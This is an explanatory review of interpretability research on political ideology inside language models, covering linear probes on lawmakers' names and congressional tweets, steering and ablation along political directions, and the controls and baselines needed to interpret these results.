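# Political Ideology Inside Language Models: Internal Representations and Steering

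## The question and the tools used to study it

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. In most research on the politics of these models, researchers ask a model questions and score its answers. In a smaller and newer body of work, they look for political information in the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, then alter those numbers to see whether the politics of the text changes too. The methods come from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks. Researchers use them to study whether a political slant is a surface habit of style or is built deeper into the computation, and whether what they have found is the model's own position or its information about other people's positions.

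In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) gave the words "Medicare for All would" to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Medicare for All is a proposal for universal government health insurance in the United States. When Tam pushed one of the model's internal vectors (a list of numbers) to the political left, the completion included "comprehensive health insurance coverage, regardless of income or employment status". When Tam pushed it to the right, the completion included "a nightmare for taxpayers". Deleting the political component altogether did not make the text neutral, since the completion still opposed the policy, describing it as "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy".

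Llama 3.1 8B is a small model by the standards of late 2026. Most of the evidence comes from models with 7 to 10 billion parameters whose developers have published the weights, because outsiders cannot examine the internals of the much larger commercial systems.

### From text to activations

Llama, like most current language models, is a transformer, a network with a stack of similar layers. The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. In Llama 3.1 8B each list holds 4,096 numbers and the stack has 32 layers. Every layer reads the lists, computes something from them and adds the result back in:

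new list = old list + attention output + feed-forward output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers pass information to one another only through it. Whatever a layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

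The attention part of a layer moves information between token positions. Its several attention heads work in parallel, each reading from the stream at some tokens and writing to it at another. In the Medicare prompt, information about "Medicare" has to reach the position of "would" before the model can continue the sentence sensibly. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model compares the final list with a stored list for every token in its vocabulary, converts the matches into probabilities and draws the next token. It then repeats the process with that token included.

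An activation is the list of numbers at a given layer and position. Researchers take activations from different parts of the model. Tam reads the whole residual stream, layer by layer. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, read the output of individual attention heads, of which Llama-2-7b-chat, one of their models, has 1,024. To their knowledge, they were the first to look for a linear political representation in large language models.

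Training has two broad stages, and either could introduce a political slant. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents. If given half a campaign leaflet, for example, it is likely to continue the leaflet. Further training then turns it into an instruction-tuned model, which answers requests in a preferred manner. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) describes this further training for Llama 3.1 as several rounds of supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), rejection sampling (generating several answers and keeping the best) and direct preference optimization (shifting the model toward the preferred answer in a pair). A slant might come from the balance of opinion in the pre-training text, or from the preferences of the people who wrote and ranked the answers.

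### Directions, probes and interventions

Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of 4,096. A researcher feeds the model many conservative texts and gets an average activation of (2, 3). Liberal texts average (−1, −1). Subtracting the liberal average from the conservative one gives (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length one. This is the direction in activation space along which ideology is supposed to vary from left to right. The researcher scores a new activation by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. The activation (2, 1) scores 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and a higher score means more conservative.

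A linear probe finds its direction by fitting instead of averaging. The researcher collects activations with known labels and finds the weights *w* that bring the prediction *w · h* (the same multiply-and-add, with *h* the activation) closest to the labels. Kim and colleagues fit one such probe to every attention head, with a penalty on large weights to keep the probe from simply memorising its examples. The probe is judged on examples left out of the fitting. For a numerical label, the usual measure is Spearman correlation, which measures how well the predicted and true rankings agree, from −1 to 1. For a two-way label such as party, it is often AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random item of one class above a random item of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

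Steering adds a multiple of a vector to the activation while the model is writing:

*h′ = h + αv*

With *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and a strength *α* of −5, adding *αv* changes the activation (2, 1) to (−1, −3) and lowers its score from 2 to −3. Later layers then compute on the changed activation. Ablation instead removes the activation's component along *v*, which gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), with a score of zero. Researchers can also ablate a whole attention head by setting its output to zero or to its average.

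A single direction may bundle many narrower themes. Sparse autoencoders try to unbundle them. Such an autoencoder is a separate network that rebuilds each activation from a large learned dictionary:

*h* ≈ constant + *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + …

Each *f* is a feature and each *a* is its strength, with nearly all strengths at zero for any given text. The dictionary has to be large because networks seem to store more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Tam's dictionary has 32,768 features for 4,096 numbers, and only 64 can be active at once. In the two-number example, suppose the dictionary has three features: "health care" at (1, 0), "taxes" at (0, 1) and "cooking" at (0.8, −0.6). With the constant at zero, the activation (2, 1) is two parts health care, one part taxes and no cooking. Its political score of 2 is the sum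 of 1.2 from health care and 0.8 from taxes. Cooking is at right angles to the political direction, so it would add nothing to the score at any strength. Tam's feature names are human guesses, based on reading the thirty tweets on which each feature was most active.

### The linear representation hypothesis

These tools work best if concepts lie along directions, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. The strong version of the hypothesis is that networks represent all their features this way, and the weak version is that they represent some of them this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples to the strong version, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because anyone can say that a counterexample isn't one of the features it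 covers.

They propose limiting each claim to a specific model, location inside the model, feature and dataset, and specifying whether the information is only readable there or the model also uses it. Tam's probing claim fits this form well: for tweets by members of Congress, the author's party can be read from layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Applying the claim to a larger model or to Brazilian politics would require a new test. As a practical standard for readability, Kim and colleagues count a concept as linear if a linear probe predicts it accurately and a more flexible, non-linear probe does no better.

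The vector that best reads a concept may differ from the vector that stores it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with "cat" and "happy". Suppose the model stores "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1, −0.75) reads "cat" cleanly, since it gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". But adding that vector to an activation would also push the activation away from "happy". A good political probe may therefore be a poor steering vector, because adding it can also affect the concepts its weights were built to cancel out.

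### Putting a number on politics

Probes need labels, and the standard one for American politicians is DW-NOMINATE (Dynamic Weighted Nominal Three-step Estimation), a score that Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s. The method uses legislators' yea and nay votes to place them on a map, where closeness shows how similar their voting records are, as Voteview's *About the project* explains. It uses no information about which bills are liberal. The main dimension, which runs from −1 to 1, separates liberals from conservatives for most of American history. A second dimension has captured splits within the parties over issues such as slavery, currency and civil rights. *Do the coordinates represent ideology?* notes that the scores also reflect party pressure and constituents' demands.

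Party labels are cruder than DW-NOMINATE scores, and they measure partisanship (which party someone belongs to) rather than ideology (where their views lie on a scale). Elizabeth Warren and Joe Manchin were both Democrats in the Congress of 2019 to 2021, but Warren was far to Manchin's left. Training a probe on party gives both the same label, while training it on DW-NOMINATE gives them different scores.

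A language model has no voting record, so researchers study its politics by asking it questions. Forced-choice tests such as the Political Compass, which has an economic and a social axis, ask the model to agree or disagree with set statements. These tests are easy to score, but they don't let the model answer that there are arguments on both sides. Their results can also reflect non-political tendencies, such as choosing whichever option comes first. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) therefore permutes the format so that these effects tend to cancel out. Open-ended prompts, such as an unfinished sentence about abortion, leave room for hedging, but someone then has to judge the slant of the response. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, adds votes on actual Swiss referendums, because a model can agree with a principle but vote against a particular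 law based on it.

### Whose politics a probe finds

A successful political probe could have found any of three things, and the training data decide which is the most natural reading.

A probe may have found the politics of a text rather than the model's own leaning. Tam's probe, for example, classifies tweets by the author's party. This requires information about how each side talks, which a model needs to predict political writing whatever its own leaning.

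A probe may have detected a person's politics. Kim and colleagues prompt the model to generate a statement by a named lawmaker and stop it at the words "In 2019, [NAME] said that". The text up to that point contains no political content beyond the name. If a probe can predict the lawmaker's DW-NOMINATE score from the activations, they must contain information about that person that the model learned in training.

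The last possibility is the model's own stance, meaning the position it takes when no one has asked it to speak for somebody else, with no implication of belief or experience. Most readers have this in mind when they hear that a model "is" liberal. It is the hardest of the three to probe for because the labels have to come from the model's own answers, whereas Congress supplies labels for tweets and lawmakers. Relying on the model's answers brings back every problem with forced-choice tests and open-ended prompts. One direction might serve all three purposes, but that would need to be tested separately, for example by checking whether a probe trained on lawmakers also tracks the positions a model takes when no prompt assigns it a role.

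### Shallow or deep

"Deep" is a metaphor, and it becomes useful only when it turns into something that could come out false. Here it means how far a leaning is built into a model's computation, judged by four tests:

1. Does the leaning survive pressure? *Political Plasticity* (2026) applies pressure by assigning the model a left or right persona, or by putting political topics into the instructions or the user's message, and then measures how far the probability of a "yes" moves. A leaning that one sentence of instructions reverses is shallow in this sense.
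2. Does it spread across issues? If a direction fitted to text about taxes also sorts text about immigration, and pushing along it moves both, something more general than a stock answer is at work.
3. Was it there before instruction tuning? Researchers can run the same measurements on the base model and its tuned successor. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) comes at this from the other end, by comparing the politics of the training documents with the stances of the resulting models.
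4. Does the output change when the researcher removes it? If ablation leaves the slant of the text as it was, the direction was either idle or not the only carrier.

The answers need not agree. Tam's *The Neutral Mask* calls a model functionally neutral if its ordinary output is balanced, and structurally neutral only if it has no partisan organisation inside. A model could meet just one of these standards.

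The methods also differ in the strength of the evidence they provide. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, rate the causal strength of probing as weak, because a probe shows that information can be read from the model but not whether the model uses it. Steering shows that a push of a given size along a direction is enough to change the text, though that direction may play little part when the model runs normally. Ablation comes closer to showing that the model depends on a component, but a null result is ambiguous because the same information may be stored elsewhere. Sparse autoencoders yield candidate themes, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends causal tests before anyone relies on them. Comparing a base model with its tuned version can show at which stage of training a leaning appeared, without explaining how it works. With state censorship,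 the source of the political pressure is known independently of the model, and audits of models given a deliberate slant can check whether a method would detect it. Questionnaires and open-ended prompts remain the evidence about what users actually get, in the format tested.

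## Predicting politicians' and news outlets' positions from activations

Members of Congress vote in public, so researchers can check whether a model's activations predict where a member stands. Kim and colleagues did this for the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021), which they chose because Llama-2's pre-training data run to September 2022 and so cover the whole term. Their list has 552 people: 449 from the House of Representatives (including non-voting delegates and members who took over a seat midway), 102 from the Senate, and the president. They labeled each person with the first dimension of DW-NOMINATE, which explains 83% of the variation in how members vote, according to the slides of their conference talk.

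### From a name to a voting record

The prompt is a request for a statement by a named person, described only as "a politician in the United States", and it ends mid-sentence with "In 2019, [NAME] said that". In Llama-2-7b-chat, each attention head's output at the end of the prompt is a list of 128 numbers.

Every head then gets a probe of its own. The researchers split the lawmakers at random into two halves of 276, fit the probe on one half and predict the scores of the other half, then swap the halves. This is two-fold cross-validation. The fitting step looks for the 128 weights *w* that make the following quantity as small as possible:

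loss(*w*) = Σᵢ (*yᵢ* − *w · hᵢ*)² + *λ*(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*₁₂₈²)

Here *yᵢ* is the DW-NOMINATE score of lawmaker *i*, and *hᵢ* is the head's output for that lawmaker's prompt. The first part adds up the squared errors. If a senator's score is −0.7 and the probe predicts −0.5, that senator adds 0.04. The second part penalizes large weights, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. This method is called ridge regression. With 128 weights and only 276 examples, the penalty makes a difference. The best result for Llama-2 rose from 0.818 without it (*λ* = 0) to 0.854 with *λ* = 1, the value the researchers chose.

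Those figures are Spearman correlations between predicted and actual scores, averaged over the two halves. The best single head reached 0.854 in Llama-2-7b-chat, 0.846 in Mistral-7b-instruct and 0.861 in Vicuna-7b. By comparison, a probe that detected only party, and ordered members at random within each party, would score about 0.75 in an evenly divided Congress. Reporting the best of 1,024 heads overstates the method's accuracy a little, but the top ten heads in each model lie within about 0.02 of one another. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised the correlations to 0.870, 0.864 and 0.885. A small non-linear network fitted to single heads did about as well as the linear probes (0.855, 0.838 and 0.872 at best), so the information is linear by Kim and colleagues' standard.

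Most of the heads that predict political position well are in the middle of the network. In layers 10 to 20 of 32, many or most heads reach correlations of around 0.8, although Vicuna's best head is in layer 24. The information is spread across many heads rather than held in a single "politics head". Averaging Llama-2's 512 best heads, half of its total, still gives a correlation of 0.848. This is not very surprising, because all the heads read from the same residual stream.

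Vicuna is a version of Llama-2 that other developers fine-tuned for conversation, separately from Meta's chat model. Four of the ten most predictive heads are the same in both models. This overlap would be very unlikely by chance, which suggests that it comes from the pre-training the two models share.

### The same probes on news outlets

DW-NOMINATE scores are public, and the models' pre-training text probably included tables of them. A model could therefore have memorised a score for each name without having a general left-right scale. Kim and colleagues raised this concern and tested it on news outlets, which have no DW-NOMINATE scores because they cast no votes.

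The researchers measured outlets' slant using scores from Ad Fontes Media, which rates American news sources from left to right. At least three analysts, balanced between left, centre and right, rate each article together, and the company combines the article ratings into a score for the outlet. The researchers took the 400 most popular outlets and rescaled their scores to run from −1 to 1. The new prompt asks for a statement from a news source in the United States and begins the answer with "[OUTLET] reported that".

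The researchers applied the weights learned from lawmakers to the news outlets without refitting them, using the 32 attention heads that had done best on lawmakers and averaging their predictions. The correlation with the Ad Fontes scores was 0.798 for Llama-2, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna. Vicuna had the lowest correlation for outlets even though it had done best of the three on lawmakers.

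The news outlet result is better evidence for a general scale than the lawmaker result, since memorising senators' scores would not help a model rank Fox News and NBC. But it is still evidence about reputations, because the internet is full of remarks about which way outlets lean, and a model trained on that text is likely to connect an outlet's name with the politicians its coverage favours. Spearman correlation also measures only order, so the result shows that the probes rank outlets roughly from left to right, but not whether a score of 0.3 means the same thing for a newspaper as for a senator.

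### Reading an essay word by word

Kim and colleagues also applied the lawmaker probes to text while a model was writing it. They asked for essays on contested topics without naming a politician, and calculated the probe's prediction at every token. In their examples from Mistral, they coloured each token blue or red according to the prediction of one head in layer 16. The prediction is liberal for the words "a woman has the right to make decisions about her own body" and conservative for the description of abortion as "the intentional termination of a human life". The talk slides show similar colouring in essays on gun control and climate change.

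The researchers judged these readings by eye and left a systematic evaluation to later work. The examples are somewhat persuasive, because the colour changes where a human reader would expect. But most of these essays lay out one side and then the other, and the probe tracks the position under discussion at that moment, which may not be a position the model takes.

A model's political leaning is hard to infer from average predictions over its essays. Each model wrote 90 essays on nine topics, and the researchers averaged the predictions of the 96 best heads over all the tokens. The averages were slightly to the conservative side of zero, at 0.143 for Mistral, 0.054 for Llama-2 and 0.048 for Vicuna. Yet in the same paper's steering experiments, an AI judge rated the models' unsteered statements on these nine topics as liberal on average. The prompts differed, so the two findings don't strictly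 conflict. The likelier problem is that the zero point comes from a fit to lawmakers' names, so a balanced essay wouldn't necessarily score zero. Comparing two passages of the same essay is safer than treating the average as the model's leaning.

### Reading party from tweets

A probe that starts from a politician's name depends on what the model has learned about that person. Tam instead used the text of 190,491 tweets that sitting members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023. Tam argues that a roll-call score places a legislator on a scale but contains no information about how partisans talk, which matters for a model that produces language. For each tweet, Tam saved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's residual stream at the last token in each of the 32 layers.

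The label here is the author's party, so the probe has to choose between two classes instead of predicting a number. Tam used logistic regression, which turns the usual weighted sum into a probability:

P(Republican) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w · h* + *b*))

A sum of zero gives a probability of one half, and larger sums bring it closer to one. The constant *b* moves the dividing line. In the lowest five layers, the probes did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.53 to 0.70. The AUC passed 0.92 by layer 14, then rose slowly to 0.945 by the end of the network.

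The signal stabilizes at roughly the depth where Kim and colleagues found their best heads, though they used an older Llama model and quite different input. It then stays readable through the last layer, as expected in a residual stream.

Tam looked most closely at layer 18, which leaves enough layers above it for steering to take effect. The cross-validated AUC there is 0.935. Tam also reports 0.945 for this layer, but the lower figure is the more cautious estimate. In a follow-up paper, Tam reports that tweets score an average of −0.086 along this direction for Democrats and 0.080 for Republicans, with standard deviations of 0.073 and 0.097. The averages are well apart, but the two groups' scores overlap, as expected given how many congressional tweets are about local fairs and national holidays.

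Subtracting the average Democratic activation from the average Republican one gives a direction with an AUC of 0.715, much worse than the fitted probe. Tam takes the gap as a sign that the model represents partisanship along more than one dimension. That may be right, but the gap alone doesn't establish it. Tweets also differ in length, topic and tone, and some of that variation will lie along the line between the two averages. Unlike simple subtraction, a fitted probe can choose weights that cancel it out.

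Tam also asked the model which party each tweet's author belonged to, and it answered correctly 64.4% of the time. This figure and the 0.945 measure different things, so the gap between them does not by itself show that the model encodes far more information than its answers reveal.

The 64.4% figure is accuracy, which requires a prediction for every tweet, including those that contain no clue, such as the "Happy Festivus" that Senator Rand Paul posts every December. AUC compares the scores of tweets in pairs, one from each party. A tweet without clues lowers AUC only slightly, because a score near the middle still ranks correctly against any clearly partisan tweet from the other side.

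If 36% of tweets contained no clue and the rest were unmistakable, a perfect reader would be right about all the clear tweets and about half of the others, for an accuracy of 82%. The same reader would have an AUC of about 0.935, since they would have to guess only when both tweets in a pair lacked clues, which would happen in 13% of pairs. By this rough estimate, the fair comparison is between 64% and a figure in the low eighties.

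Some of the remaining gap must arise because the probe was trained on a huge set of labelled congressional tweets, while the model was given no examples. Tam concludes that the model encodes more partisan signal than its answers show, and that it uses this signal implicitly in framing and tone. The results are consistent with the first claim, but supporting the second would require an intervention on the activations.

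### Other Congresses and the European Parliament

The lawmaker result holds up well in repeat tests on American politicians. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the procedure with Llama-2 and two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and again got 0.854 for Llama-2. Nourji then tested the three Congresses that sat between 1999 and 2005, and the best heads scored between 0.798 and 0.874.

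Politicians' positions were harder to predict in Europe. Nourji studied the 695 members of the European Parliament of 1999 to 2004, who came from 15 countries. The political scientists Simon Hix, Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland had already applied the NOMINATE method to the parliament's roll-call votes, so each member has a left-right score much like an American lawmaker's. Nourji changed only the year in the prompt and the description of the person, who was now called a politician in the European Parliament, and trained new probes on these scores.

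| Measure in Nourji's study | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116th Congress, best head | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| European Parliament, best head | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
| Agreement between the two rankings of heads | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The European probes also generalized less well to members they were not fitted on. For Llama-2, the best head's correlation was 0.133 lower for these members than for those used in fitting, compared with a drop of 0.023 for Congress.

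The American lawmakers of the same years were easy to place, so the age of the data can't be the main reason for the weaker results. Nourji suggests that English-language training text mentions most members of the European Parliament less often than members of Congress, that much of the writing about them is in other languages, and that Europe's left-right divide may not match the American one. The study can't separate these explanations. Llama-3.1 might have done best because of its broader multilingual training, but Qwen-2.5 had similarly broad training and did little better than Llama-2.

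The last row of the table shows how far the same heads are informative about both legislatures. Nourji ranked all of a model's heads by how well they predicted scores in Congress, ranked them again for the European Parliament, and compared the two lists. The agreement was 0.85 to 0.92, compared with 0.95 to 0.99 between different Congresses and 0.48 to 0.62 when one of the lists came from a prompt that only asked the model to spell American politicians' names backwards. So the heads that are informative about American ideology are largely the ones that are informative about European ideology, though a head could still arrange American and European politicians along different directions in its 128 numbers.

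In an appendix, Kim and colleagues came closer to testing the direction itself by applying Llama-2's American probes, unchanged, to 411 political parties outside the United States. The probes' predictions had an overall correlation of 0.531 with left-right scores from the Manifesto Project, a research group that codes party programmes. The correlation was 0.920 in New Zealand, 0.916 in Australia, 0.883 in Canada and 0.845 in the United Kingdom, but weak or negative in some other countries. The national figures are imprecise because each country has only a handful of parties, but the four countries with high correlations are all largely English-speaking. This suggests that an American scale may work in countries that resemble the United States in language and party system, but not reliably elsewhere.

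### Reading photographs with a text probe

Some newer models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, accept pictures as well as text. Qwen3-VL cuts an image into patches and converts them into vectors that pass through the same layers as word tokens, so a direction learned from text can be tried on a photograph. Zhang's (2026) master's thesis, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, did this with a direction fitted to lawmakers' names and DW-NOMINATE scores. Zhang asked the model to describe a picture in one sentence, calculated the probe's score for each image token, and averaged the scores.

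On 550 official portraits from the 116th Congress, the average score had a Pearson correlation of 0.54 with the member's DW-NOMINATE score. Pearson's correlation compares the values themselves, not only their order. Zhang also tried 1,367 images that members had posted on Twitter since 2017, a mixture of rallies, crowds, graphics and memes. With the images averaged for each member, the correlation was 0.58.

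Zhang acknowledges that the portrait result may come from the model recognising the faces. The portraits show the same people whose names were used to fit the probe, and the highest scores often cluster around the face. If the model identifies Elizabeth Warren from her photograph, it could place her politically as it does from her written name. The probe could also pick up visible differences between the parties, such as their share of women, without the model recognising anyone. Zhang argues that even recognition would be informative, since it would mean that a face and a name lead to the same political direction. That is fair, but it is a claim about how the model links its information on known people, which is much weaker than claiming that it detects ideology in a picture.

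The Twitter images are a somewhat better test because many of them are not portraits, though they can also contain the member's face or name. Zhang then ran the probe on 25,000 general photographs from the website Unsplash. Dense cities, diverse crowds, Pride symbols and public transport scored as liberal, while open country, cattle, cowboys and petrol stations scored as conservative. These photographs had no labels to check the scores against, and Zhang identified the themes by eye and presents them as hypotheses.

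### Newer and larger models

The text models in all these studies are small. Kim and colleagues repeated their analysis on Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and again found predictive heads in the middle layers. Nourji's largest model has 8 billion parameters, and Nourji lists larger ones as untested.

*Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026), a study of eight instruction-tuned models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, provides the closest evidence on model size. The researchers built a liberal-conservative axis from ten pairs of opposed words, rather than from politicians or vote scores. For each pair, they subtracted one word's activation from the other's, then averaged the ten differences. They made 32 more axes the same way, including good-bad and soft-hard, and rebuilt all of them after instructing the model to respond as a liberal Democrat or as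 a conservative Republican.

Without any instruction, the positions of 9,493 common words on Llama 3.1 8B's liberal-conservative axis were unrelated to their positions on its good-bad axis (a correlation of 0.02). Words on the liberal side tended to fall on the good side under the liberal instruction (0.75), while words on the conservative side tended to do so under the conservative instruction (0.79).

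The larger models behaved much like the smaller ones. For each of eight models, Kozlowski and colleagues measured how the angle between each pair of axes differed between the liberal and the conservative instruction. Three-quarters of the way up the network, these differences correlated at 0.84 on average between any two models. They also correlated at 0.64 on average with the differences between simple word-association models trained separately on liberal and on conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails.

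So a political axis of some kind is present in models up to 70 billion parameters, and it is organised similarly across four model families. This experiment didn't test whether that axis would rank members of Congress as well as the small models' probes do. It is still a reason to be careful with any of these probes, because Kim and colleagues' prompt also puts the model in a role, that of the named lawmaker. If a one-sentence instruction can change how the political axis relates to other concepts, a probe fitted in that role may give different results outside it.

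## What the probes might be measuring instead of ideology

A probe that predicts lawmakers' scores may be picking up something that correlates with ideology in American politics rather than ideology itself, most obviously party membership. The model may also have memorized politicians' published scores, and tweets differ in style and subject as well as politics. Finally, a probe with enough weights can fit almost any set of labels.

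### How far party alone would get

In the modern Congress, almost all Democrats vote to the left of almost all Republicans, so members' parties alone give most of the left-to-right ranking. Kim and colleagues give no benchmark for how well party alone predicts the ranking. The one below is a rough, unpublished calculation.

If a Congress were half Democratic and half Republican, with every Democrat to the left of every Republican, party alone would account for three-quarters of the variance in members' left-right rank. With ranks spaced evenly from 0 (furthest left) to 1 (furthest right), the average Democrat would be at 0.25 and the average Republican at 0.75. The gap between those averages contributes 1/16 to a total variance of 1/12.

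Now take a predictor that gives all Democrats one score and all Republicans a higher one. If the ties stay in place, its Spearman correlation with the true ranking is √0.75, or 0.866. If it puts the members of each party in random order instead, the correlation is 0.75. And if its order within each party agrees with the true order at a correlation of *r*, the total is

0.75 + 0.25*r*

A party label alone would beat the best single head in each of Kim and colleagues' three models by the first figure, since those heads scored between 0.846 and 0.861. The second figure is the fairer comparison, because a probe outputs continuous numbers, which rarely tie. On that benchmark, Llama-2's 0.854 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.42, and the averages of 32 heads correspond to 0.46 to 0.54. So the heads seem to contain some information about who is more liberal within a party, but much less than the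 headline correlation suggests. These estimates are rough because they assume that the probe separates the parties perfectly.

Kim and colleagues also report R², the share of the variation in the actual scores that a probe explains. It is 0.82 to 0.83 for their best heads. An R² above 0.8 does not prove that a probe detects anything finer than party. If, for illustration, the party averages were −0.4 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.15 within each party, party alone would explain 90% of the variation.

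Calculating the correlation separately among Democrats and among Republicans would test this directly, but Kim and colleagues do not report those figures in their paper or its appendix. Schein, one of the co-authors, had reported such figures in an earlier study, *Measurement in the Age of LLMs* (O'Hagan and Schein, 2023), which used a model's answers rather than its activations. That study asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to score every senator of the 2015–2017 Congress from left to right and averaged its answers over many orderings of the list. The scores had a correlation of 0.97 with DW-NOMINATE overall, but 0.83 within one party and 0.72 within the other. O'Hagan and Schein attribute much of the overall correlation to how easily the two parties can be separated.

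Even the lower of those two is well above 0.42, so a language model can contain a good deal of within-party information. The comparison is loose because senators are better known than most House members, and a full answer can draw on more of the network than one attention head. Switzerland shows a similar pattern. *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.963 between a model's scores for members of parliament and their voting records, but also found that the model captured the differences among Social Democrats poorly.

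### Scores stored with names

Cross-validation offers no protection against DW-NOMINATE scores that the model memorised in pre-training, because the probe would only have to read them out.

If the heads contained faithful copies of the published scores, the probes would order the members of each party almost perfectly, and the calculation by party suggests that they don't. More likely, the model associates a name with a party and perhaps with a reputation as a firebrand or a moderate. Names also give clues to gender and ethnic background, which differ between the two parties' delegations, so a probe might beat chance even on a member who barely appears in the training text.

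The transfer to news outlets is Kim and colleagues' best answer to this objection. But by the same arithmetic, a predictor that identified only which half of the left-right ranking each outlet was in would score 0.75, and the actual results ranged from 0.72 to 0.80. The transfer is good evidence that politicians and outlets share a left-right distinction in these models, but weaker evidence of a finely graded scale.

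Another way to deal with names is to remove them. O'Hagan and Schein had GPT-3.5 score a sample of 250 tweets from each senator and compared the results with the score it had given the senator's name. Among Democrats, the two agreed closely once the model set aside tweets it judged non-ideological. Among Republicans, they agreed only when the prompt also asked the model to explain its reasoning before scoring. This is some evidence that the scores reflect more than a lookup by name, at least in GPT-3.5's answers.

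### What a probe can fit

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They trained probes to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels and used that label wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence. Grammar can't help predict these labels, so a probe can do well only by memorising each word's label. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

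| Probe on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The non-linear probe was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task and was far less selective, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. But the linear probe still reached 71.2% accuracy on random labels, so even a linear probe can memorise a lot.

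Kim and colleagues ran their own controls by altering the lawmakers' scores and refitting the probes. When they shuffled the scores at random, the correlation fell to about 0.15. When they replaced each score *y* with sin(10*y*), which rises and falls several times between −1 and 1, the best heads reached a little over 0.5. Cubing the scores, which keeps their order but changes their spacing, left the rank correlation almost unchanged and cut R² to about 0.6.

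The 0.15 is about what chance would produce. If the labels were random, a single head's correlation, based on two halves of 276 lawmakers each, would typically differ from zero by about 0.04, and the highest of 1,024 heads would reach roughly 0.14. So the evaluation does not leak answers. But this control can't measure selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's sense. In their experiment, words from the training sentences reappeared in the test sentences, so memorising their labels helped. Each lawmaker appears only once in Kim and colleagues' data, so any probe, however flexible, would fail on shuffled scores, because memorising one lawmaker's random label doesn't help predict another's.

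The labels in the sine control still separate the parties fairly well, but with the sides reversed. A typical Democratic score of −0.4 becomes sin(−4) = 0.76, and a typical Republican score of 0.5 becomes sin(5) = −0.96. A probe that detected only party could therefore predict these labels fairly well. The cubed scores also do little to rule out a party-only probe, because cubing stretches the differences within each party relative to the gap between the parties, which would lower R² for that probe too.

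A better control would preserve the differences between parties but remove all finer ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a similar control to study chain-of-thought reasoning (the intermediate steps a model writes before answering). The researchers trained probes to predict which activations from the written reasoning would let a model solve a task when inserted into a direct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could use position alone to help predict success. The researchers therefore shuffled the true labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average AUC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

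The political equivalent is to shuffle DW-NOMINATE scores separately within each party. A probe fitted to the shuffled scores could still reach about 0.75 in an evenly split Congress. Any improvement on that by the real probe would reflect information about differences within the parties.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks make those tasks trivial and unlike real language, since the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations contain nothing useful for predicting random labels, because its own method scored 74% on them even though it was expected to have little capacity to memorise. Both objections matter if selectivity is meant to measure the overall quality of a probe, but they matter less when the control targets a particular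 shortcut, such as recognising who wrote a tweet.

### Recognising the author

That shortcut is a real possibility in Tam's study. The dataset lists the account and date of every tweet, but Tam describes only five-fold cross-validation and doesn't mention keeping authors or periods separate. Fewer than about a thousand people served in Congress during those years, so the average author must have contributed close to 200 tweets or more. A random split would put nearly every author in both the training and test data.

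Some authors are easy to recognise from their writing style. Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa, a Republican, writes "wk" for "week" and "cmte" for "committee". A probe that learned to associate those abbreviations with Republicans would label Grassley's test tweets correctly without detecting ideology. One tweet by Senator John Cornyn consists of the words "Ice cream?" and a link. A probe that confidently labelled it Republican would have to be using something other than ideology.

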